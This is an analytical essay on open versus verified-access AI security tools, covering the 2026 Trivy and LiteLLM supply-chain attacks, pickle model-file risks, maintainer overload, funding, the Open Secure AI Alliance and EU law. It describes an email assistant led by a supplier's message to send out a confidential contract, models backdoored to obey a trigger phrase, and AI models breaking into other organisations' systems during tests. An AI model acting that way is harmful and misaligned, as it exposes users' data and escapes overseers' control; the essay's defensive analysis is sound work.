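Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give approved defenders capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. The argument for such programmes is strong in theory, because the companies can verify users, monitor what they do and revoke their access, while defenders get a better model than any attacker can download.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser supports the argument. In March 2026, Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* reported that Claude had found 22 security flaws in Firefox, 14 of them highly severe. Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview, which found 271 vulnerabilities before the release of Firefox 150, according to the news story *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said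 that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively," though he gave few details about how serious the 271 flaws were.

Axios points out that Mozilla has far more resources than many open-source projects. If checking each of the 271 reports took two hours, one full-time person would need about 14 weeks, before fixing anything. A volunteer with five hours a week would need about two years, and an open-weight model with similar abilities could well be released before then. A volunteer project therefore needs people to check and fix the reports as well as access to a model.

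Small defenders benefit when large ones get access. Mozilla's fixes, for example, reach everyone who updates Firefox. This is a good reason to give the maintainers of widely used software access first.

It doesn't help with problems specific to one organisation. Nobody at Mozilla or Anthropic can fix a weak password on a small company's firewall or a badly written permission rule for its email assistant. Small companies are also the least likely to apply for a special programme, or to be able to show an AI company a record of security work. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that open AI widens participation among institutions with few resources, and describes tiered access as a possible compromise.

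Supporters of verified access could correctly reply that open models are just as available to whoever is attacking those institutions, but withholding the next model won't remove the ones already in circulation. Verified access can extend the defenders' head start, and open tools let far more defenders use it. Large suppliers and small users therefore probably need different things, and restricting the most dangerous models is compatible with publishing most scanners.

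### Where the balance differs

Evaluation harnesses and scoring software probably favour defenders most. Attackers can practise on them, but anyone who opens an account with a commercial assistant can practise on the real product. Rules for detecting attacks are nearly as safe to share. An attacker may read them and disguise a message to avoid a match, but sharing a rule still forces everyone who copied the old attack to change it.

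Programs that find and repair flaws, like those from the AI Cyber Challenge, help attackers and defenders more equally because they have to prove that a flaw exists before they fix it, and an attacker can stop after the proof. Defenders have the advantage if they run the program on their own software before release, when nobody else can see the new code. Attackers may have the advantage with old software that rarely gets updates.

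Penetration-testing frameworks clearly help criminals, as the server counts show. But withdrawing the established ones would achieve little, since copies are widespread and criminals also pirate the commercial alternatives. It is less clear whether to publish a new framework that makes difficult attacks easy for beginners. Its developers could first show it to the makers of the affected products, like the researcher who warned the companies two months early.

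Open-weight models are the hardest case because their effect depends on how capable they are and because release can't be undone. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends evaluating and controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. A developer could test a new model's hacking ability before release and compare it with that of the best existing open-weight model. If the new model can't carry out attacks better or more cheaply, releasing it gives attackers very little.

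That comparison can miss a gradual change. If every new open model is 5% better at attacks than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, but after 15 releases the best open model will be about twice as good at attacks as the first.

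## What happens when the open tools themselves are attacked or neglected?

An attacker can exploit an open tool by tampering with the copy that everyone else downloads, so that each person who installs it gives the attacker access to their system. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

Security tools make attractive targets. A scanner has to read whatever it checks, so people give it wide access. They often run it in a build pipeline (the automated steps that test, package and publish software), where it may update itself without anyone looking. Scanners normally open hundreds of files, so this activity doesn't alarm anyone.

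Suppose the company with the email assistant scans its code after every change. The scanner only needs to read the code, but the pipeline that runs it may also hold the password for publishing new versions and the keys to the company's cloud and AI accounts. If it does, anyone who controls the scanner can copy them.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two open-source tools, Trivy and LiteLLM, within five days. Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. ARMO (2026) reports that it has been downloaded more than 100 million times from Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software images. The malware in Trivy carried the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Five of the seven AI Cyber Challenge teams used LiteLLM to pass requests to language models.

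According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a badly configured part of Trivy's build system in late February and stole a token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials. GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the project's official advisory, explains that the replacement took a few days, so the attacker could have used an old token that still worked to read the new credentials.

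On 19 March, the attacker released a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 and altered two companion programs used to run Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Many pipelines request such a program by its version tag, a label that the project can move to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on one program and all seven on the other. Pipelines that had requested the same version for years now received malicious code, which copied passwords and keys and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

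Aqua Security says the attack was contained at 20:38 UTC, about three hours after it began. According to the advisory, the malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours, but one companion program was available for four and the other for twelve. On 22 March, the attacker returned and put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, where they stayed for about ten hours.

The European Commission was among the victims, having received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the security service for EU institutions, has high confidence that the attacker used it to get a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on 19 March. The Commission's staff received the first alerts five days later, by which time the attacker had been able to search for more credentials. Later, 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from the Commission's web-hosting service appeared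 online, relating to the websites of up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies.

Attackers hit LiteLLM on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the attack began with the copy of Trivy it used for security checks. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, states the link as fact. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* also reports that LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the compromised version of Trivy.

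The available logs don't support that last claim. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that every pipeline run sampled from 19 to 24 March had installed a clean version of Trivy, and that there was no sign LiteLLM used the companion program with the 76 moved tags. Someone may have run a bad copy of Trivy on their own computer or in another job, but nobody has shown where that happened.

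There is better evidence that the same people attacked both projects. Spammers flooded the public discussions of both attacks, and 89 of the 95 spam accounts that Boost Security had identified in the Trivy discussion also appeared in LiteLLM's. The overlap doesn't show how the attackers got into LiteLLM. Trivy is the most likely route, partly because the LiteLLM job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets, including the password for publishing on PyPI.

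### How long it lasted and who noticed

LiteLLM said the two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and news reports repeated the figure. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more believable because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute.

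The attack was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug in the malware made it start new processes endlessly, which crashed a machine. FutureSearch claims in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Callum McMahon, who made the report, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to decide what to do, according to Willison (2026).

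Another researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page. An hour later, the attackers closed it from the hijacked account of LiteLLM's chief executive. Of the 334 comments under the warning, 293 were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" Many of these came from the accounts of real developers, whose logins had probably been stolen too. A user who trusted the chief executive's account might have thought the warning was a false alarm.

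The number of victims is uncertain because one company's machines may download the same package hundreds of times. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. In August, the security company CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500, but ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* notes CloudSEK's warning that exposure doesn't prove a break-in.

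In May, attackers also published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main store of JavaScript software, and two on PyPI, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack says LiteLLM was unaffected because it doesn't use Mistral's package.

### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can also carry an attack in its file. Python developers have long saved models with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. The computer follows these instructions when it opens the file. Most instructions do something like create a table of numbers, but an attacker can add one that runs a program. Loading a pickle file from a stranger is therefore about as risky as running their software.

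Safetensors files avoid this attack because they contain no instructions. The email company would still be at risk if it chose to run separate Python code that came with the model, or if the numbers encoded planted behaviour, such as obeying any email that contains a certain phrase.

Many older models exist only as pickle files, so model-hosting sites scan them for dangerous instructions. In December 2025, the security company JFrog described three flaws in PickleScan, a widely used open-source scanner, each of which could let a malicious file pass as clean. The maintainer had fixed them that September. Like garak's keyword detectors, a scanner that looks for known dangerous instructions can also miss new ones.

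Scanners and loading programs can also interpret the same file differently. PyPI dealt with a similar problem in ordinary Python packages, which often come as ZIP files. The popular installer uv unpacked some of these files differently from other installers, so a checker could have examined one set of contents while uv's users received another. PyPI now rejects files that can be unpacked in conflicting ways, and it has no evidence that anyone exploited the difference through PyPI.

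### Too many reports and too few maintainers

Neglect can give an attacker a way in. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, had a single volunteer maintainer who had said publicly that he was struggling to keep up. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped for about two years, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. The project had given Jia Tan permission to publish, so changing stolen passwords promptly wouldn't have prevented this attack.

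AI has made maintainers' time even scarcer. The curl project, whose program for transferring data runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. In 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. At 5%, the team has to disprove 19 false reports for every real one, which would take about half a working week if each took an hour.

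Language models can write a convincing report in seconds, while a maintainer still has to read the code to find out whether the flaw exists. Ending the reward removes one reason to send bad reports, though it may also discourage skilled researchers who did the work for money. By April, Stenberg was saying that more of the reports were good, but that there were so many he spent hours a day on them.

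In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. People had checked the vulnerabilities before reporting them. Anthropic said the first fixes were appearing but didn't say how many vulnerabilities had been fixed. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, it said more than 99% of the flaws found by that model were still unpatched.

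Many of the Mythos findings were new, so some delay in fixing them is expected. Still, until a flaw is fixed, users remain as exposed as they were before it was found, or more exposed if the list of unfixed flaws leaks. If AI systems find 100 flaws a month in a project whose maintainers can fix 20, a model that finds more will only make that list grow faster. Ten reports with correct, tested patches would help a volunteer maintainer more than 100 reports without patches.

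### Exact versions and waiting periods

Users can protect themselves from a bad release by specifying a program's hash, which changes if anyone alters the code, instead of a version tag, which someone can move to different code. LiteLLM's official Docker image used fixed versions of its components, and its users escaped the March attack.

Requesting a program by its hash protects users only if that copy doesn't fetch something else that can change. Some users had requested one of Trivy's companion programs by its hash, but copies from before April 2025 still fetched the other companion by its tag. Users of those older copies whose pipelines ran during the attack got a safe copy of the first program and a malicious copy of the second.

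GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which marks releases that nobody can change, was also misleading. It appeared next to the altered tags, perhaps because the attacker had deliberately locked them after adding the malware. The badge meant only that the code would stay the same, so malicious code could carry it too.

Another defence is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, because people often find and remove malware within that time. None of the bad Trivy or LiteLLM releases in March stayed up for more than about 12 hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them all. Yet PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

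Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, so PyPI advises people to exempt security updates from the delay. Waiting also helps only if someone else checks new releases in the meantime. If everyone waited three days and nobody checked, the malware would arrive three days later. PyPI works with researchers who scan new packages without installing them on real systems, and their work benefits everyone who waits.

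### What signatures, build records and component lists prove

A digital signature shows that whoever controls a certain private key approved a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. OpenSSF, the foundation that adopted OSS-CRS, has published a tool for signing AI models. A signature helps users detect a file that was altered on a download site, but it can't show whether the right person controlled the key. After the Trivy attack, the advisory included instructions to check the signature's date as well as its validity. The signatures on version 0.69.2 were from 1 March, before the malicious releases.

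A valid signature does not guarantee that a release is safe. After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with stronger controls and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on 21 October this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that, the day after the attack, LiteLLM believed the attacker had used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the pipeline and start the release, one to approve it and one to delete the records. LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early account were wrong or incomplete. If this part was right, requiring a second person's approval didn't help, because the attacker could act as both people. The malicious package stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the attacker was testing stolen Amazon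 credentials within about four and a half hours of taking them.

A provenance record shows which source code and build system produced a file. The October record for LiteLLM's Docker image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names could have blocked the installation. People would easily miss the extra hyphen, and the record protects only those who check it.

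Provenance would also have helped in March, when the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal pipeline and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM and another victim, telnyx, have since adopted a PyPI system that lets users see whether a release came from the project's usual pipeline.

Reading the public source code wouldn't have exposed either of the March attacks, because the malware was only in what users downloaded, never in Trivy's main code or LiteLLM's public repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) warns about this kind of mismatch between source code and published packages. People who installed Homebrew's official version of Trivy were safe because Homebrew, a service for installing software, builds it from the source code. Other users can build a program themselves and compare the result with the published package, if the same code always produces an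 identical file.

A component list, or software bill of materials, names the packages inside a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, can also record AI models and datasets. With such a list, the email company could quickly check whether its assistant contained LiteLLM, even if another package had brought it in. But LiteLLM's own list wouldn't normally have included Trivy, because Trivy was a tool in the pipeline and not part of the product. CERT-EU therefore recommends an inventory of the pipeline's tools as well.

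| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Which key approved this exact file | Who controlled the key, and whether the code is safe |
| Provenance | Which source and build system produced the file | Whether either was compromised |
| Component list | Which packages, models or datasets a product contains | Whether they have flaws, or whether the list is complete |

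Signatures, build records and component lists don't show that the code is sound. A release of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw could have had a valid signature, an accurate build record and a complete component list. A model's component list might name the training data correctly without showing that someone had poisoned it.

### Are closed suppliers safer?

Aqua Security has found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which include a version of Trivy, though it has a commercial reason to emphasise that its paying customers were safe. It builds these products on separate systems with separate credentials, and adds new open-source code to them only after a delay and a security review. These are good precautions, and they depend on money and organisation, not secrecy, so an open project with enough staff could take them too.

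Closed-source software has also suffered supply-chain attacks. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. The updates carried SolarWinds' valid signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The first went out in March, but nobody publicly identified the back door until December, after the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

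Nine months is far longer than the few hours that the bad Trivy and LiteLLM releases lasted, but the difference is weak evidence about open and closed software in general, because the attackers had different aims. The SolarWinds attackers were spies who wanted to stay hidden, and they broke into only a small share of the networks they could have entered. TeamPCP stole credentials as fast as possible and boasted about it. A patient attacker can get into an open project too, as happened with XZ Utils.

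Openness made the March attacks easier to investigate. Outsiders could read LiteLLM's pipeline settings and some of its logs, which is how Boost Security found that a common explanation of the attack didn't fit the evidence. SolarWinds' customers could examine the program they had received, but they could learn about the company's build system only from what SolarWinds and its investigators chose to publish. But users of a volunteer project may have no contract and no staff to call during an attack, while a commercial supplier usually provides both.

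The email company can't avoid the risk by buying a closed assistant, because closed products also contain many open-source components. Its supplier might use LiteLLM without mentioning it. The company could ask the supplier for a list of components and a promise to report any bad release that reached the product. It could also give the assistant as little access as possible, so that a malicious update could steal fewer passwords.

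## Who pays for the ecosystem, and who controls it?

It costs money to run separate build systems, replace stolen passwords promptly and review every release carefully, and free downloads don't bring any in. A fairly small group of governments, foundations and companies covers these costs. These funders usually have some say over what gets built, and they can stop paying.

### Four ways of paying

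The UK government pays for Inspect through its AI Security Institute. The institute's predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million, and the institute has since reported funding of £66 million a year. That covers all its work, including tests of unreleased models and research grants, so Inspect must cost far less. The institute gets a tool that suits its own work, which the public can also use as a frequently updated harness.

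Less of the money goes to routine maintenance. In September 2025, the Inspect Evals team expected to have only 1.2 full-time staff. If each person cost £100,000 a year, doubling the staff would have cost another £120,000 a year, less than 0.2% of the institute's annual funding.

Companies can also pool their money. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the money comes from five corporate groups. OpenSSF and a fund called Alpha-Omega manage the grants, which are meant to help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated security reports.

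Alpha-Omega had already made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, or roughly $290,000 each. Amazon credits Alpha-Omega's work with helping to make package publishing safer for the programming language Rust and with fixes for critical flaws in Node.js and PyPI. At the same average, $12.5 million would pay for a little over 40 grants. Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, wants to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects", but split evenly among even 100,000 projects, the money would come to only $125 each. Most of it will therefore have to go to shared tools and a few important projects. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project warns in the same announcement that grants alone won't solve the problem. Several of the funders also sell the AI models that make these reports so easy to write, so they are partly paying to deal with a problem their own products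 helped cause.

A company that owns an open tool can assign staff to it, as NVIDIA does with garak. Users get a maintained scanner free, and NVIDIA doesn't need to negotiate a budget with anyone. The cost isn't public. NVIDIA also decides which improvements to accept, and it could move the staff to other work next year.

Companies spend far more on open-source security when they can sell the result. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat backed Lightwell, which supplies tested fixes for open-source packages, with $5 billion, 400 times the pooled grants. Red Hat promises to send the fixes back to the original projects, so other users should benefit too. But one of its engineers describes the mission as meeting the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers, so a package that none of them uses may have to wait.

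The German government pays for upkeep directly through the Sovereign Tech Agency, which it set up in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund to commission maintenance of widely used open-source components. In 2024, the agency agreed to invest €686,400 in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Part of the work was to let people build FreeBSD without administrator rights and get an identical file each time. The project announced in 2025 that it had achieved this, so outsiders can now check published copies for the kind of tampering that hit LiteLLM.

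| Who pays | Case | Sum | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year for the whole institute | Inspect and part of Inspect Evals |
| Pooled company grants | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | Too recent to judge; Alpha-Omega's earlier grants paid for audits, fixes and security staff |
| Company that owns the tool | NVIDIA and garak | Not public | A maintained scanner |
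| Public fund for upkeep | Sovereign Tech Agency and FreeBSD | €686,400 | Builds that outsiders can verify |

The German approach seems best suited to neglected components, because the agency pays for specific maintenance and has no product to sell. But it isn't designed to produce new tests for AI agents. A government institute that runs such tests every week is better placed to do that.

### Akrites

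Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also helped found Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June 2026 with seed money from Alpha-Omega. Its staff are to collect reports of flaws in critical open-source software, work on them in confidence, and send fixes to the original projects before attackers can exploit the flaws. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will take over as maintainer. This could rescue neglected code, but users will need a way to verify who has taken over, since Jia Tan gained access to XZ Utils by offering to help.

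Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each Akrites member must pay a fee and lend one to ten engineers. Twenty members would supply 20 to 200 engineers, whereas OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time of Heartbleed. By August, Akrites' chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, had already received thousands of reports, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates. If there were 3,000 reports, merging the duplicates would save maintainers from reading 900. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September and plans to release its software as open source.

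Akrites members choose between three tiers with different benefits. If a higher tier included earlier warnings about flaws, Akrites would have the same problem as 0DIN's paid edition, which gives priority to those who can pay.

Akrites also has rivals. Poireault counts at least five such initiatives announced between May and July, including Lightwell and the Open Secure AI Alliance. Unless they coordinate, several of them could send the same report to an overloaded maintainer.

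### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with nearly 40 companies on 27 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Eight days later it had more than 120 members. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing at the launch, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that they and Meta still hadn't joined.

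Three of Akrites' founders stayed out of the alliance, although it builds on Akrites' work. They are evidently willing to help repair open-source software, but the alliance also campaigns for open-weight models. NVIDIA warns policymakers in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that blanket restrictions on leading open systems would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers.

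Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he worried about people using open-weight models as weapons and wanted mandatory safety tests for all AI models, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. The absence of OpenAI and Google is harder to explain, because both have released open-weight models and, according to Tech.eu, both reportedly signed the open letter that led to the alliance. When Tech.eu asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that several big companies hadn't signed and that hundreds of others were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

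Many of the members would profit from wider use of open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, cloud companies rent out the machines, and security companies sell products to protect them. Weatherford said NVIDIA was trying "to get ahead of the conversation" about regulation. Anthropic's position suits its business too, because it sells access to closed models. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, and the Hugging Face break-in is evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. But lawmakers should expect the alliance to argue for openness even where the evidence is weaker.

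Members' contributions cover most parts of an AI agent. HPE is working on a system for verifying the identity of programs. Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find software flaws, debate them and prove which are real. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) also lists two small Cisco models that locate known vulnerabilities in code, and Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier from Mistral.

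Some of the best-known contributions, including garak, Safetensors and Cedar, are years older than the alliance. Collecting them in one place may help people find them, but the alliance didn't create them. Other work mainly benefits the contributor's customers. For example, CrowdStrike adapted an NVIDIA model to write search queries for its own commercial product, and reports 96% accuracy in internal tests.

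### SAFE, a proposed exchange of AI incidents

The alliance's most original idea is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, through which organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation published on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

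Suppose a company's email assistant reads a supplier's message and tries to send a confidential contract to a stranger, but a permission rule blocks it. The company has lost nothing and has no flawed code to report, so other companies would normally never hear about it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that reports of such near misses would be the most valuable. Failures of AI agents often have no patch and no fixed signature, so the existing system for reporting software vulnerabilities doesn't suit them.

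Under the draft, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would also publish a preliminary report within 30 days, subject to legal and security limits. Investigators would examine the whole system, including the model, its tools, the staff who supervised it and any cloud supplier whose controls had failed. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the records they might need, such as prompts, logs, software versions and approvals.

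Only a restricted group would see the raw reports, but the exchange could use them to produce public goods. After several near misses like the one with the contract, it might publish a test that any company could run, or a rule that blocks an agent's outgoing connections unless someone has approved the destination.

How well the exchange works depends on how many organisations report. If each of 120 members has an independent 5% chance of seeing a certain failure in a given year, the chance that at least one sees it is 99.8%. If members report only a tenth of what they see, the chance that the exchange receives a report of the failure drops to 45%.

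The Linux Foundation's model for SAFE is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, mainly about unsafe situations that didn't end in an accident. Pilots have a strong reason to take part, because the US aviation regulator generally won't penalize an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The Linux Foundation can promise confidentiality, but it can't waive a fine or stop a customer from suing. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it not to report unless governments add similar legal protection.

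OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, aren't members of the alliance. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own machines, but only OpenAI has the full record of what its agents were told to do and how its controls failed. The exchange is meant to cover both open and closed systems, which will be difficult if the developers of closed ones don't take part.

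### What the alliance has delivered

On 2 September, five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. SAFE was still a proposal at that point. The handover makes it harder for NVIDIA alone to change the rules or end the project, although the foundation gets much of its income from member companies, including NVIDIA.

The alliance has continued to gain members. GitLab, a software company, announced in October that it had joined (*Building AI security in the open*, 2026). It pointed to its public code and documentation, but described this as an extension of work it was already doing. When Tech.eu asked whether the alliance was just symbolic, Weatherford cited the large number of participants, which is weak evidence because a company can join without building anything new.

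Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training methods for finding and reducing risks in AI models. Microsoft and several alliance partners helped develop it. Artificial Analysis has built the suite's list of risks into a public index that compares open and closed models. The index uses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't get a good result by refusing everything.

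This useful contribution appeared within about four months of the alliance's launch. But NVIDIA and Microsoft both develop AI models, and they wrote the list of risks that the index now uses to compare models. If they left out a risk that their own models handle badly, the index could miss it. Since the suite is public, outsiders can at least read the list and propose additions.

### When shared infrastructure changes hands

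In September, NVIDIA also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform and have shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

NVIDIA doesn't own Hugging Face yet. In early December it still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine for large mergers and don't show that the department will try to stop this one.

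Open-source licences limit what a new owner can do with existing code. Anyone with a copy of Safetensors can keep using, changing and sharing it, whatever NVIDIA decides. Hugging Face had also offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which gives the project a host outside the company.

Licences don't oblige anyone to release the next version on the same terms. In March 2024, the company behind the database Redis put new versions under more restrictive licences. Within days, former contributors forked the last open version as Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and the Linux Foundation. Redis added an open-source licence again in 2025. The fork succeeded because experienced developers left Redis to work on it and rich companies paid for the work.

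It would be harder to fork Hugging Face's website. If the average model took up 10 gigabytes, one copy of 3 million models would fill 30,000 terabytes, which at $20 per terabyte a month would cost $600,000 a month, excluding the cost of downloads. A rival could save money by copying only the most popular models, but it would still have to persuade millions of people to change where their software downloads models. A licence also wouldn't give the rival Hugging Face's staff, user accounts or malware scanners. NVIDIA values the staff enough that the price includes up to about $1 billion to retain employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

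NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will stay open to the whole industry and won't require NVIDIA's chips. Keeping that promise would suit NVIDIA's chip business. But a general promise of openness might not stop NVIDIA from favouring its own products in small ways, such as by making the default software run best on its hardware.

The purchase would also reduce the number of independent voices in AI security. NVIDIA and Hugging Face are two of the five companies that the Linux Foundation says wrote the SAFE draft. NVIDIA has also invested in OpenAI. If OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face again after the sale, Hugging Face's managers will have to investigate a company that their parent has invested in. They might still publish everything, but outsiders would have more reason to ask for an independent report.

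### What European law requires

Two EU laws treat open-source projects differently from ordinary suppliers. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It distinguishes volunteers, manufacturers and a new category, open-source stewards.

A volunteer who fixes a garak detector in her spare time has no duties under the Act. A company that sells an email assistant is a manufacturer and must meet the full requirements, including for the product's open-source components. A steward is an organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. Stewards can include foundations and some companies that publish software without making money from it.

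Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent they are involved. The authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with an early warning due within 24 hours. Most of the Act, including the article on stewards, applies from 11 December 2027. In 2026, OpenSSF published guides to the Act, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026).

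The Act also addresses free riding. If the email assistant's manufacturer finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it writes. The maintainer still has to review the fix without pay, but the manufacturer can't legally keep it in a private fork.

The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source AI systems, but not those supplied for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, or for prohibited ones. Transparency duties also remain, so the provider of an openly licensed chatbot may still have to ensure people are told that they are talking to a machine.

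Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of open models don't have to prepare some of the technical documents that other developers must supply. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model, under a licence that allows people to use, change and share it. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. Even exempt developers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

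The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

The EU rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

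Neither law provides regular funding for maintainers. The Cyber Resilience Act may lead manufacturers to pay for more upkeep, because they are responsible for the components they use. It may also lead them to send long security questionnaires to volunteers, who already have little time.

### The risks of public money

Public funding can protect projects from depending entirely on companies, but governments can attach conditions of their own. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew from a $1.5 million grant that the US National Science Foundation had recommended. The money would have paid for tools to automatically check every new package on PyPI. The terms required the foundation to promise that it wouldn't run programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of US anti-discrimination law. The promise would have covered all the foundation's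 work, and the government could have reclaimed money it had already spent.

Less than three months later, Anthropic pledged the same amount over two years, partly for similar work. PyPI's users benefited because a private donor was available, but their security now depends a little more on an AI company.

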